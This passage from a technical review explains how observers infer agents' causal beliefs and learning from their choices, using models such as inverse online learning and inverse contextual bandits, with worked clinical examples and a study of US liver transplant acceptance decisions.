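Treatment a almost always leaves patients without plaque, and treatment b almost always leaves them with it. Overall, 50 per cent of patients without plaque are healthy, compared with 40 per cent of those with plaque. A doctor who thinks the treatment affects tangles as well as plaque uses these figures and prefers a. Another doctor thinks the tangles came first and influenced which treatment each patient received. Half of all patients have tangles, so this doctor gives equal weight to the groups with and without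 tangles, expects 40 per cent of patients to be healthy under a and 50 per cent under b, and prefers b.

Both doctors want healthy patients and have done the arithmetic correctly. They might disagree only about whether someone measured the tangles before or after treatment. In the organ example, we knew adjusting was right because the example specified the causes, but here the data fit both graphs equally well.

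The observer works out which graph a doctor has in mind by constructing datasets in which chosen variables are independent of the rest. Suppose plaque is independent of everything else in the data, but one treatment goes with better health and fewer tangles. If the doctor prescribes both treatments equally often for every such dataset, then every route from treatment to health in the doctor's graph must pass through plaque. Similar tests show which variables are next to each other on a route. If tangles lie on no route from treatment to health, but the doctor prefers one treatment when only tangles are related to the choice of treatment, then the doctor must regard tangles as a confounder.

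Ellis and Thysen prove that an agent's choices across a finite number of carefully chosen datasets are enough to reveal the outcome the agent cares about, the confounders it adjusts for, and the shortest causal routes from the action and from each confounder to the outcome. Choices don't reveal a longer route when a shorter one already accounts for it. For example, a doctor may think that plaque harms health partly by causing tangles. If the treatment affects only plaque, this doctor makes the same predictions as one who has never heard of tangles, because the overall relation between plaque and health already includes the effect through tangles.

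This is the most practical of the three theories because the agent only has to choose among ordinary actions, but it needs strong assumptions. The agent must believe each artificial dataset and forget the previous one. An experienced surgeon, for example, would probably not set aside twenty years of patients to accept a table of 80. The agent must also never revise its graph in response to the data. Ellis and Thysen defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people's causal explanations soon become independent of the data that suggested them. They also assume that the agent cares about a single outcome, and that whenever two variables in the graph directly cause a third, one of the two directly causes the other.

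### One distribution for each action

All three theories recover beliefs about what would happen under each action separately. Dawid argues that a decision needs nothing more. Someone with a headache who is considering two aspirins needs one probability distribution for how long the headache will last with the aspirins, and another for how long it will last without them. Call the distribution for action a P_a. The person then chooses the action with the smallest expected loss,

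L(a) = E[L(Y)], with Y drawn from P_a.

The calculation doesn't use any relationship between the two durations for the same headache, so Dawid calls splitting the outcome into Y(0) and Y(1) "entirely unnecessary for our purposes".

An observer can keep the definition of the perceived effect, since it is the difference between the averages of the two distributions. But choices that depend on expected outcomes cannot reveal how the agent believes the outcomes with and without the action are related in each case. Two clinicians could both know the true survival rates for sicker patients with and without a transplant, yet one might think transplants save 15 in a hundred and kill none, while the other thinks they save 30 and kill 15. They will make the same choice about every offer, whatever the alternative treatment, and would place the same bets on any outcome that somebody could later check.

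The two clinicians might choose differently if they minded causing a death more than failing to prevent one. If each death caused counted twice, the first clinician would still see a net gain of 15 per hundred, while the second would see 30 − 2 × 15 = 0. But they would then no longer be choosing by expected survival.

### How a false causal belief survives

People's choices help create the records they learn from. Ellis and Thysen describe a firm that thinks education is the only thing that makes workers productive. Suppose this is roughly true of majority workers, but among minority workers education is unrelated to productivity. The more majority workers the firm hires, the stronger the link between education and productivity in its own data, and the more it favours the better-educated group. If it hired more minority workers, it might change its mind.

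Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, asks how costly such mistakes can become. In the basic model, each person has a favourite action and pays a cost θ for taking the other one. The action has no effect on the outcome, but people estimate its effect from everyone's past choices, controlling for whatever variables they think relevant or have data on:

Δ(x) = E[Y | a = 1, x_C] − E[Y | a = 0, x_C].

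Here x_C stands for the variables the person controls for. The estimate is right if those variables capture all the confounding, and may be badly wrong otherwise.

Spiegler's main example concerns parents who wonder whether chess improves school maths. The children who like chess are exactly those who are good at maths, and playing makes no difference. As an invented illustration, suppose that 20 per cent of children like chess, good maths performance is worth 1, and playing reluctantly lowers a child's payoff by 0.5. If only the children who like chess play it, every player is good at maths and nobody else is. A parent who mistakes this correlation for an effect of chess will sign up a child who hates it. If every parent did so, the average loss would be 0.4 per child.

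But as reluctant children join, a larger share of the players are bad at maths, and the apparent benefit shrinks. If a share r of the reluctant children play, the apparent effect is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8r). The share settles at r = 0.25, where the apparent effect of 0.5 equals the cost. The average loss is then only 0.1. The parents still believe that chess helps a lot, and their choices keep producing records that support the belief. An observer who saw them accept the cost of 0.5 could correctly infer that they expected a benefit at least that large.

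Spiegler then lets parents differ in what they control for. If the sets of control variables are nested, so that for any two parents one controls for everything the other does, the average loss is at most γ(1 − γ), where γ is the share of children who like chess. This bound is 0.16 with the figures above and never more than 0.25. If the sets are not nested, as when some parents control for country of origin and others for social class, the bound rises to the larger of γ and 1 − γ, here 0.8. Both bounds assume that the child's taste alone determines performance and that the control variables are merely correlated with taste.

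Nesting helps because better-informed people remove some of the confounding that would mislead the rest. Suppose a preventive health measure is useless and nobody enjoys it. People who control for age see that it does nothing and don't take it. People who ignore age cannot vary their behaviour with it, so age and the measure don't become correlated. The controls are not nested when one kind of business analyst controls only for financial factors and another only for technical ones. Each kind's decisions then follow its own factor, which creates a correlation that the other kind mistakes for an effect. If the technical analysts controlled for nothing, the controls would be nested and neither kind would make the mistake.

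Controlling for more variables can also create an error. Suppose a useless treatment goes almost only to patients who live near a hospital, and survival depends only on fitness. Half the patients live nearby and half are fit, independently of each other. A clinic has already enrolled everyone who is both fit and local. Among patients outside the clinic, nearly all the treated are unfit, because they are local but not enrolled, whereas half the untreated are fit. Someone who adjusts for enrolment will conclude that the treatment lowers survival by about 38 percentage points, while the raw comparison correctly shows no effect. Spiegler adapts this case, in abstract form, from a guide to good and bad controls by Cinelli and colleagues.

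The same approach works for actions with real effects. In another of Spiegler's examples, avoiding extreme sports raises the chance of staying uninjured by 50 percentage points at any age, but young people are both keener on the sports and less prone to injury. Suppose there are equal numbers of young and old people, nine in ten young people like the sports, nine in ten old people dislike them, and acting against one's taste lowers utility by 0.3. If half the population controls for age, the other half sees a benefit of only 23 points and follows its tastes. If 80 per cent control for age, the rest see a benefit of 28 points. People who control for age avoid the sports whether they are young or old, so having more of them weakens the misleading correlation for everyone else.

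Spiegler's bounds describe a steady state, and it is an open problem whether people who learn this way generally reach one. Feedback can also strengthen a false belief. Spiegler cites a 2020 study by Oster with evidence that selection partly explains the apparent benefits of food supplements. People who follow advice to take supplements tend to do other healthy things too, so the advice strengthens the correlation between supplements and good health on which it is based.

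### An accurate prediction and a wrong belief about the past

An agent can reason flawlessly about accurate information and still form a false belief about an effect. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) simulate a doctor who consults a machine learning model before choosing a dose of chemotherapy. The model predicts survival from body weight alone, using data on 1,000 past patients who all received some treatment. The doctor doesn't see those data, but treats the prediction as evidence about how well the treatment works.

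In the simulated world, survival in months is 12 − 0.1 × weight + dose, plus a little noise. Past patients of weight 80 received 12 units on average, so the model predicts 16 months for a new patient of that weight. The doctor can give 10 or 20 units. The extra 10 units would actually add 10 months, and the doctor gives them if they seem likely to add more than 5 months.

Suppose a doctor knows the rest of the equation and starts with the right estimate of the treatment's effect, one month per unit, but is certain that past patients of this weight received 30 units. Survival without treatment would be four months, so if the model predicts 16 months, the doctor must conclude that each unit adds only 0.4 months. The extra ten units then seem to add only four months, so the doctor gives the lower dose and the patient loses ten months of life. Without the prediction, the doctor would have given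 the right dose.

The sign of the effect can also flip. In a smaller worked case, Nyberg and colleagues show that the same perfectly calibrated predictor is consistent with an effect of +1 per unit if the average past dose was one unit above zero on the model's scale, and with an effect of −1 per unit if it was one unit below.

The main simulations give the doctor some uncertainty and shift one prior belief at a time, with 50 runs per setting. When only the belief about the treatment effect was wrong, the prediction corrected it and outcomes improved. When only the belief about past doses was wrong, the prediction made a correct estimate of the effect less accurate, and in some settings patients did worse than without it. Errors about the general level of survival changed decisions only when they were extreme. Using between 2 and 32 patient characteristics instead of one made almost no difference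 to what the doctor learned.

The results all come from a synthetic setup with linear equations, in which the doctor sees a single prediction and updates by Bayes' rule. They don't measure how often real doctors go wrong in this way, but they do show that better reasoning would not prevent the harm. In the worked case, telling the doctor the average past dose is enough to restore the right decision.

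An observer who saw only the low dose would correctly infer that the doctor expected little from the treatment, but could not trace the mistake to the belief about past doses. Choices from before the prediction would at least show that the doctor had once expected more. With a longer record, an observer can try to estimate how the agent's beliefs change.

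## Following beliefs that change with experience

A clinician who has lost three transplant patients in a month may hesitate over the next organ. The calculations so far would pool all of that clinician's choices and produce one perceived effect per context, possibly one the clinician never believed. Chan and colleagues therefore add an assumption called continual adaptation: cases are ordered in time, and the agent's policy may change from one case to the next in response to experience. This assumption is weak, since an agent that never changes its mind also satisfies it. The perceived effect becomes τ̃(x; t), the effect the agent expects in context x given its experience before case t.

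In machine learning, online learning means learning from cases one at a time, as they arrive. Chan and colleagues call their method inverse online learning because it works backwards from an agent's choices to its beliefs and how it revised them.

### How the agent learns

Chan and colleagues first describe the agent's side. For each case t:

1. A context xₜ arrives. It does not depend on earlier cases, but the mix of cases may change over time.
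2. The agent predicts both outcomes as weighted sums of the features, μ̃₁ = ⟨xₜ, ω₁⟩ and μ̃₀ = ⟨xₜ, ω₀⟩. The brackets mean that the agent multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.
3. The agent acts with a probability that depends on the two predictions, and then sees the outcome of the action it took.
4. The agent revises its weights by some update rule f, which takes the old weights and the new case and gives new weights. The rule may be biased, and it may have a random element.

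Suppose the clinician in the organ example describes each patient by two numbers, a constant 1 and another that is 1 for sicker patients and 0 for the others. The weights for a transplant are (0.90, −0.25), so the clinician expects survival of 0.90 for less sick patients and 0.65 for sicker ones. The weights for waiting are (0.80, −0.20), which gives 0.80 and 0.60. The perceived effects are +0.10 and +0.05, as before. With α = 20 and β = 0.05, the clinician accepts 73 per cent of offers for less sick patients and 50 per cent for sicker ones.

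Now the clinician accepts an organ for a sicker patient, who dies. They expected 0.65 and got 0, an error of −0.65. Suppose they correct each weight involved by 2 per cent of the error, or −0.013. The transplant weights become (0.887, −0.263), expected survival for a sicker patient falls to 0.624, and the perceived effect falls to +0.024. The chance that they accept the next such offer drops from 50 to 37 per cent. The same rule gives these results for other experiences with one sicker patient:

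| Experience | Perceived effect, sicker | Perceived effect, less sick | Acceptance, sicker | Acceptance, less sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | +0.050 | +0.100 | 50% | 73% |
| Accepted, patient dies | +0.024 | +0.087 | 37% | 68% |
| Accepted, patient survives | +0.064 | +0.107 | 57% | 76% |
| Declined, patient dies | +0.074 | +0.112 | 62% | 78% |
| Declined, patient survives | +0.034 | +0.092 | 42% | 70% |

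The belief about less sick patients moves too, although none of them was involved, because both groups share the constant weight.

The estimates of a clinician who kept to this rule would end up fluctuating around the true survival rates. But if a death after a transplant moves the weights twice as far as the rule says, and three in four sicker patients survive a transplant, the upward and downward steps balance at an expected survival of 0.60 instead of 0.75. If the clinician correctly judges survival with waiting to be 0.60 as well, they will come to believe that transplants don't improve sicker patients' survival, and more experience will not correct this belief.

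### How the observer models the agent's memory

The observer sees the contexts, actions and outcomes, but neither the weights nor the update rule. Chan and colleagues estimate both with neural networks, which they train together. The model has four parts:

- **Memory.** A list of numbers, Mₜ, summarises what the agent has taken from its past. It follows a normal distribution whose mean and spread come from a network with four inputs: the previous memory and the previous context, action and outcome.
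- **Decoding.** A second network turns the memory into the weights ω₁. The weights ω₀ stay at zero.
- **Perceived effect.** This is the weighted sum τ̃ₜ = ⟨xₜ, ω₁⟩.
- **Choice.** The agent acts with the probability given by the logistic rule, with the same α and β throughout the record.

The current context enters only at the third step. If it also went into the memory, the decoding network could produce different weights for each patient. Such weights could reproduce any pattern of choices, so they would no longer describe a general belief. Because the memory excludes the current context, it has to hold weights that work for whichever patient comes next.

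Chan and colleagues chose a weighted sum partly because they doubt that doctors consider higher-order terms when judging a patient's prospects, and they note that clinical guidelines often use linear cut-offs. A weighted sum is also easy to interpret because it gives each feature a weight. A network that combined the memory and the context freely might predict better, but it would not provide these weights. However, the weighted sum cannot represent a clinician who thinks, say, that an old liver is acceptable for a very sick patient but not for a healthier one, unless the observer adds that combination as a feature.

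When beliefs change, fixing ω₀ at zero also hides which of the two perceived outcomes changed. A death after a refusal lowers what the clinician expects from waiting, but this appears in the fitted model only as a rise in ω₁, just as if the clinician had become more hopeful about transplants. The records show that the clinician declined the offer, but to conclude from this that the belief about waiting changed, the observer has to assume that people learn about an action only from cases in which they took it.

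Chan and colleagues use a flexible network to learn the update rule because they doubt the assumption, made in many models of behaviour, that people update by exact Bayesian inference. The network can learn that an agent gives too much weight to recent cases or to very bad ones, as when a clinician counts one death as if it were two.

### Training with hindsight

The networks should make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Calculating that probability exactly would mean averaging over every sequence of memories the agent could have had, which is intractable. Chan and colleagues instead maximise a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm. In slightly simplified notation,

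log p(actions) ≥ E_q[Σₜ log π(aₜ | τ̃ₜ)] − Σₜ E_q[KL(q(mₜ) ‖ p(mₜ))].

Here p(mₜ) is the distribution of the agent's memory under the model of the agent, and q(mₜ) is the observer's estimate of that memory from the records. The first term is larger when the estimated memories predict the actions well. KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The second term therefore penalises memories that explain the choices but that the agent is unlikely to have formed from its earlier cases.

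To estimate the memory at case t, a recurrent network runs backwards from the last case to case t, processing one case at a time and carrying along a summary. Another layer combines that summary with the estimated memory from case t − 1. The network can run backwards because the previous memory already summarizes the past, and the remaining evidence is in what the agent did next. If a clinician declines the next ten offers, their memory at case t was probably pessimistic. Training repeatedly draws memories from q, calculates the bound, and adjusts all the networks, α, and β to raise the bound.

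The backward network takes in the current context and action, which the model of the agent's memory excludes. The penalty makes the estimated memories less likely to simply encode the choice they are meant to explain. This protection may be weak when there are few records, and Chan and colleagues warn that their method works best with abundant data and can otherwise overfit. They also stress that it gives only "one plausible explanation" of an agent's behaviour. Real records rarely contain the agent's true beliefs, so researchers have to test methods of this kind on simulated agents.

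### Assuming that the agent learns by Bayes' rule

Hüyük and colleagues make stronger assumptions about the learner but need less data about each case. They start from the contextual bandit, a standard problem in which an agent faces a series of contexts, picks an action in each, and learns only that action's reward. In inverse contextual bandits, an observer sees the contexts and actions but never the rewards, and tries to infer how the agent's beliefs developed.

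In the main version, rewards are a weighted sum of features plus noise of variance σ². The agent's belief about the weights is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. After choosing an option with features x and receiving reward r, the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

Σ_new = (Σ⁻¹ + x·xᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

μ_new = Σ_new(Σ⁻¹μ + r·x/σ²).

Under this rule, each new case changes the belief less as experience accumulates. Suppose a clinician's initial belief about a single group of patients carries as much weight as 49 patients. If they expect a 0.65 chance of survival and the patient dies, their expectation falls by 0.65/50 = 0.013, the same step as in the worked example. After 450 more patients, a death at the same expectation would lower it by only 0.0013. The order of the cases does not affect the final belief, so the model cannot represent a clinician who overreacts to recent deaths.

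Since the rewards are missing, the estimation alternates between two steps. The first uses a guess at the true weights and the agent's initial belief to draw many possible reward histories that fit the recorded choices. The second revises the guess to make those histories more probable. Another version drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that beliefs drift by random steps, which favours gradual change. It can be applied to more kinds of agent, but it doesn't estimate the true weights.

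The reward in this method is whatever the agent seems to value about an option. For organ allocation, Hüyük and colleagues define it using features of the patient and the organ. They leave out survival, partly because including it would require strong assumptions about how deaths change beliefs. The inferred weights therefore mix what the agent expects with what it wants. Chan and colleagues use recorded outcomes, which link the beliefs more closely to a particular effect.

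To test their method, Hüyük and colleagues took real features of patients and organs and let seven simulated agents choose between them. The table gives the mean error in the estimated beliefs, averaged over five runs:

| Simulated agent | Assuming equal weights | Assuming fixed beliefs | Bayesian learner | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth from the start | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
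| Bayesian, explores by sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Bayesian, favours uncertain options | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Bayesian, never explores on purpose | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Learns the truth suddenly | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Learns at a steady pace | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

The Bayesian version did best for agents that were Bayesian. For the agent that learned suddenly, it did hardly better than assuming that every feature had equal weight. The drift version did better for that agent, and its advantage for the last two was small. Fitting ten periods of the record separately usually gave larger errors than assuming that beliefs never changed, because each period had few choices and each fit used no information from neighbouring periods.

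### Agents that update in batches

Many recommendation systems keep one policy for a batch of decisions and revise it only when the batch ends. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the inverse problem to such agents and replaces the slow sampling of unseen rewards with a single optimisation.

Their agent estimates the reward weights from all earlier batches by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero. It then picks the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and an exploration bonus c·u(s), where u(s) measures how uncertain the agent still is about an option with features s. Each choice therefore gives the observer an inequality. If the agent picked s₁ over s₂, then

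⟨θ, ΦΨ⁻¹(s₁ − s₂)⟩ ≥ c·[u(s₂) − u(s₁)].

The vector θ holds the true reward weights. Xu and colleagues replace the unseen rewards with their expected values, so the matrices Φ and Ψ depend only on the features of options the agent chose earlier, which the observer knows. IBCB then looks for the smallest θ that satisfies the inequalities for all the choices. This is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly.

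Xu and colleagues tested IBCB on 20 simulated batches of 1,000 choices. They put the inferred weights into a simulator, ran the same learning algorithm again, and counted how often it repeated its original choices. With noise-free rewards and an agent that used the bonus, the match was 88 per cent for IBCB, 83 per cent for a method that assumed fixed beliefs, and 81 per cent for the Bayesian version of inverse contextual bandits. When the methods had only the first half of the record, in which the agent was still a novice, the figures fell to 84, 75 and 73 per cent. Training took about 7 seconds for IBCB, 37 for the fixed-belief method and 86 for the Bayesian one. The comparison disadvantages the Bayesian method, which assumes the agent updates after every choice and was so slow that Xu and colleagues trained it on a sample of the data.

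IBCB did less well on film ratings when the agent explored at random instead of using a bonus. It matched 84 per cent of the final policy's choices, while the method that assumed fixed beliefs matched 87 per cent. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because IBCB does not account for the randomness in such an agent's choices. IBCB also gains much of its speed and accuracy from being given the form of the learning algorithm, which an observer of a hospital would not know.

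### Trying an action to learn about it

An agent that tries an action to learn about it can appear to believe that the action helps. Suppose a clinician thinks that a new kind of liver lowers survival by 0.02, but values the experience of using it as much as a 0.07 gain in survival. With α = 20 and a threshold of zero, the clinician accepts 73 per cent of these livers, and an observer who ignores exploration infers a perceived effect of +0.05. If the value of further experience halves after some months, acceptance falls to 57 per cent and the inferred effect to about +0.015. The observer would wrongly conclude that the clinician had lost confidence in the livers, although the clinician's belief that they slightly lower survival never changed.

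Random exploration distorts the inference differently. In Hüyük and colleagues' model, the agent draws one possible set of weights from its belief and acts as if they were true, so it experiments more when it is less certain. A clinician's best estimate of an effect might stay at +0.15 while its standard deviation shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05 as evidence comes in. If they accept whenever the value they draw is positive, acceptance rises from 84 to 99.9 per cent. With the same α and threshold, the logistic rule converts this into a rise in the perceived effect from +0.08 to +0.33, even though the clinician has only become more certain and still expects the same benefit.

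Inverse online learning would make both errors, because it can represent a change in acceptance only as a change in the weights. Chan and colleagues think that excluding agents that explore is a minor limitation in medicine, and suggest that later versions might count expected information as part of the outcome. The observer would then need to know how much the agent values information, which would be hard to infer from choices alone.

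If the observer does know how the agent explores, exploration becomes useful evidence. Unlike an agent that always chooses the same option, one that adds a bonus for uncertainty keeps trying an inferior option until it is fairly sure that option is worse. It needs roughly four times as many tries if the gap between the options is half as large, so the number of tries indicates the size of the gap. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* develops this idea for bandits without contexts and proves a trade-off between how much an agent explores and how well anyone can estimate its rewards.

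Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, do the opposite and discard the early choices. They assume that after some cut-off the learner picks the best option more than half the time in every context, and they fit a policy only to the choices after that cut-off. A later cut-off leaves fewer but more reliable choices. In simulations with 50 features and 200 options, the error was large for very early and very late cut-offs and smallest in between. With the best cut-off, chosen in hindsight, the observer estimated the direction of the true weights about as accurately as the learner did, without seeing any rewards. A simple rule that discards the first N^0.9 of N choices, or about 4,000 out of 10,000, came close to the accuracy of the best cut-off when the record was long.

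This works for finding out what is true, but an observer who wants to detect misperception needs the choices that Kong and colleagues discard. Their assumption also rules out lasting mistakes. The clinician who counts deaths twice will eventually make stable, predictable choices, and an observer who relies on late choices would mistake the clinician's settled belief for the true effect.

There are also limits on what any method can recover from a learner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who knows only that the agent has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The observer can identify good actions by guessing that the agent's latest action is the best one. But for every method of estimating the sizes of the rewards, there is some no-regret learner for which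 the error does not shrink to zero. The bandit result above avoids this limit because it assumes a particular kind of learner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues can recover the sizes of the rewards from how often the agent takes each action, if it follows the softmax rule and its estimates converge to the truth. They also need the sensitivity of the agent's choices and a fixed sum for all the rewards, because choices alone do not determine the rewards' scale and zero point. Here again, an observer looking for persistent errors cannot assume that the estimates converge to the truth.

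### Drift that looks like learning

A memory flexible enough to fit any kind of learning can also fit changes in choices that have nothing to do with learning. Chan and colleagues' model holds α and β constant. If surgeons become more afraid of lawsuits and their threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the model can fit their new choices only by lowering the perceived effect by 0.05 in every context, even though the surgeons' beliefs about transplants haven't changed.

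This happened in one of Hüyük and colleagues' own tests. They simulated 2,500 organ allocations in which clinicians first went by waiting time, switched to a score based on three blood tests when a guideline required it, and went back when it was withdrawn. The drift version followed both switches, with a mean error of 0.31 against 1.16 for a method that assumed fixed beliefs. Its output describes the switches as changes in belief, although the simulated clinicians had only complied with a rule. Hüyük and colleagues say that their method does not identify an agent's real intentions. They also advise investigators to know before running it when they expect behaviour to change, rather than look afterwards for explanations of whatever trends appear.

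In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues explain the long-run behaviour of animals by letting the reward, and so the animal's motive, switch over time. With inverse online learning, a change in behaviour would instead be explained by a new belief.

A change in the mix of cases should not distort the inferred belief if the records describe the cases fully and the weighted sum is the right form. If the weighted sum is the wrong form, the fitted weights can change while the belief stays the same. Suppose a clinician always thinks that transplants add 0.05 to survival at sickness grade 10, 0.15 at grade 20 and 0.05 at grade 30. While most patients are between grades 10 and 20, the best-fitting weight on sickness is positive. If later patients are mostly between grades 20 and 30, the weight becomes negative, and the clinician appears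 to have reversed their opinion.

Unrecorded changes in the cases are a worse problem. If the clinician can tell good organs from poor ones and accepts only the good, the acceptance rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent when the share of good organs does. With α = 20 and a threshold of zero, the inferred effect then drops from +0.07 to zero. Changes in the cases can also cause methods to fail if they rely on outcomes improving as the agent learns. Hüyük and colleagues tested one such method, which ranks later choices above earlier ones, and its error was about three times that of assuming equal weights. They point out that sicker patients may arrive later and do worse however much the policy has improved.

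Beliefs can also change for reasons outside the case records. The doctor in Nyberg and colleagues' simulation changed their mind because of a computer's prediction, and real doctors learn from journals and conferences. The memory in Chan and colleagues' model includes only the agent's own cases, so the model can only represent the effect of such news as either a random jump or a response to the patients seen just before.

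The observer can test whether changes in choice depend on outcomes by shuffling the outcomes among cases with the same context and action. If the model captures learning from experience, its predictions should get worse. If they don't, the model's memory is tracking something else, such as the date. Worse predictions would still not prove that the agent's beliefs changed, because a patient's death can make a surgeon more afraid of being sued without changing what they expect from the next transplant.

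Neuroscientists have gone further in separating learning from other kinds of change, since they control what their animals see and the reward for a correct answer. *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* splits the change in an animal's policy between trials into a part explained by a learning rule and noise. Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, replace the fixed learning rule with a neural network. Theirs closely resembles Chan and colleagues' model, with a logistic choice based on a weighted sum and a network that updates the weights after each trial.

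Liu and colleagues first simulated mice whose learning depended on several past trials. A network that used only the latest trial did not capture this dependence, but one with a memory did. They then studied real mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen a pattern appeared on. They fitted the update rule to some mice, and it predicted other mice's learning more accurately than a standard reinforcement learning rule did. The mice tended to become less accurate after a wrong answer, and they learned more after a run of rewarded trials.

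Predicting the choices of agents left out of the fit is a stronger test than predicting more choices by the same agents, because one agent's private drift should not help to predict another's. But a new national guideline would shift all clinicians' choices at once, so the rule could pass this test without capturing how any of them learns.

Another way to limit what the memory can account for is to specify how the agent goes wrong. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs but forms them from a corrupted memory of what it has seen and done. Using particle filtering, the observer keeps many guesses about how limited that memory is and what the agent currently remembers, and after each action gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it well. Such a model has far less freedom to represent a change of preference as a change of belief. But if the agent's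 errors have some other source, the model will still attribute them to bad memory.

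## The study of liver transplant offers

In the main real-world test of inverse online learning, Chan and colleagues applied the method to US records of transplant centres accepting or declining livers offered to their patients. According to *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, a review of research on refused organs, one US study found that centres accepted only 8,882 of 23,740 livers (37.4 per cent) for the patient at the top of the list. *Most Liver Transplant Candidates Receive Donation Offers*, a 2012 news release from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that most candidates who died or came off the waiting list had received at least one offer.

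### Who decides, and between what

For each offer, the context x describes the organ, the patient and any earlier refusals of the organ. The action is to accept or decline, and the outcome is how long the patient survives. The United Network for Organ Sharing, which keeps the registry, found that an offer's place in the sequence strongly predicts whether it is accepted and is associated with "many hidden factors" (UNOS, 2020).

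The study treats a whole transplant centre as the agent because of the form of the available data. A centre's policy can change even when nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose two surgeons handle equal numbers of offers, and one accepts 70 per cent while the other accepts 30 per cent. If the second retires and the centre hires someone like the first, its acceptance rate rises from 50 to 70 per cent. Under the logistic rule with α = 20, this corresponds to a rise of about 0.04 in the perceived effect.

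A candidate whose centre declines an offer may still receive a transplant later. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* models the choice as transplanting now, waiting or leaving the list. Of the 45,635 candidates in that study, 63 per cent eventually received a liver and 17 per cent died waiting. The effect a centre believes accepting will have therefore depends on what it expects from later offers.

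Suppose a patient would survive the year with probability 0.75 with the liver on offer, 0.85 with a better one and 0.40 with none. If a better liver has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time, declining gives a survival probability of 0.625, so the effect of accepting is +0.125. If that chance is 80 per cent, declining gives 0.76 and the effect is −0.01. A centre could therefore become much more willing to decline because better livers are more likely to arrive in time, without changing its opinion of transplants.

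### The weight on the MELD score

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) is a score for how sick a liver patient is, based on three blood tests: creatinine, bilirubin and INR, a measure of clotting. Chan and colleagues estimated the weight of each feature in the perceived effect at two-year intervals. When MELD came into use in 2002, it was the main consideration in accepting an offer. Its weight later fell, and the policy stabilized.

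If these weights describe beliefs, centres at first thought that the benefit of accepting a liver depended heavily on the patient's score, and later thought that the score mattered less. Chan and colleagues suggest that clinicians no longer wanted to rely on a single number, and that some declined livers even for high-scoring patients in the hope of a better match. They cite a 2012 study by Jennifer Lai and colleagues, which they say found that 84 per cent of patients who died waiting had scores of at least 15 and had previously declined an offer.

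That figure gives weaker support than it seems to. *An Examination of Liver Offers to Candidates on the Liver Transplant Wait-List* excluded candidates whose final score was below 15, so a final score of at least 15 was a condition of entry, not a finding about those who died. The study also covers only offers from 2005 to 2010, and a single figure for those years can't show that refusals for high-scoring patients had become more common since 2002.

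Changes in the allocation rules are another possible explanation. Hüyük and colleagues applied inverse contextual bandits to the same national registry, using data from 1995 to 2020. They modelled the choice of which waiting patient should receive each liver, with eight features, and measured each feature's importance as its share of the total weight:

importance of feature i = |βᵢ| / Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

In 2000, INR was the least important of the eight. INR and creatinine gained importance after 2002, when MELD was introduced, and lost some towards the end of the decade. By then, more patients were receiving "exception points", extra priority for conditions such as liver cancer that the blood tests miss. INR and creatinine gained importance again from 2015, when a cap on those points took effect. Bilirubin, also part of MELD, did not gain importance until 2008, and Hüyük and colleagues can only suggest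 reasons for the delay.

Hüyük and colleagues treat the match as evidence that their method detects real changes in practice. But the clinicians may only have been complying with the rules, so those changes may not reflect changes in their beliefs. This concern applies less to Chan and colleagues' result, because allocation rules largely settle who gets an offer, while a centre is free to refuse one. The rules still change which patients the offers are for, though, which can alter a fitted weight.

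Relative weights are also hard to interpret because each factor's share depends on the weights of the others. If MELD has a weight of 3 and donor age a weight of 1, MELD's share is 75 per cent. If centres learn that donor age matters more than they thought and its weight rises to 3, MELD's share drops to 50 per cent, even though the centres' view of MELD has not changed.

### After a refusal

Chan and colleagues also measured how centres reacted to outcomes. The decision boundary separates offers a centre would probably accept from those it would probably decline, and they measured how far it moved after one case. When a centre had declined an offer, a bad outcome moved the boundary further towards accepting than a good outcome did. The clinician in the earlier worked example, who corrected each weight by a share of the error, did the same.

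The timing makes this harder to interpret. The model passes the outcome of one case to the agent's memory before the next case, but the next offer may arrive within hours, when nobody yet knows how long the first patient will live. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the delay but argue that the strongest signal is usually a death very soon after the decision, which the data would capture. For later deaths, though, the model bases the agent's choices on outcomes that the real centre did not yet know.

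Some of the apparent reaction could then come from differences in patients' health that the records miss. In a month when a centre's patients are unusually sick in ways that aren't recorded, more of them will die after refusals, and the centre may accept more livers. This could appear in the model as learning. Shuffling outcomes among similar cases would not rule this out, because it would also break the link between these deaths and acceptances. A better check would give the model each death only from the date it happened.

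### Predicting which offers a centre accepts

Nobody recorded what the centres believed, so Chan and colleagues compared methods by how well they predicted choices in records kept out of the training data:

| Method | How it predicts a choice | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse online learning | Weighted sum of features, with weights that change over time | 0.824 | 0.677 |
| Deep imitation | Neural network with a fixed policy | 0.803 | 0.655 |
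| Linear imitation | Weighted sum with fixed weights | 0.798 | 0.647 |
| RCAL | Classifier that also restrains the rewards its scores imply | 0.797 | 0.662 |
| Adapted counterfactual method | Picks the action with the better estimated outcome | 0.553 | 0.510 |

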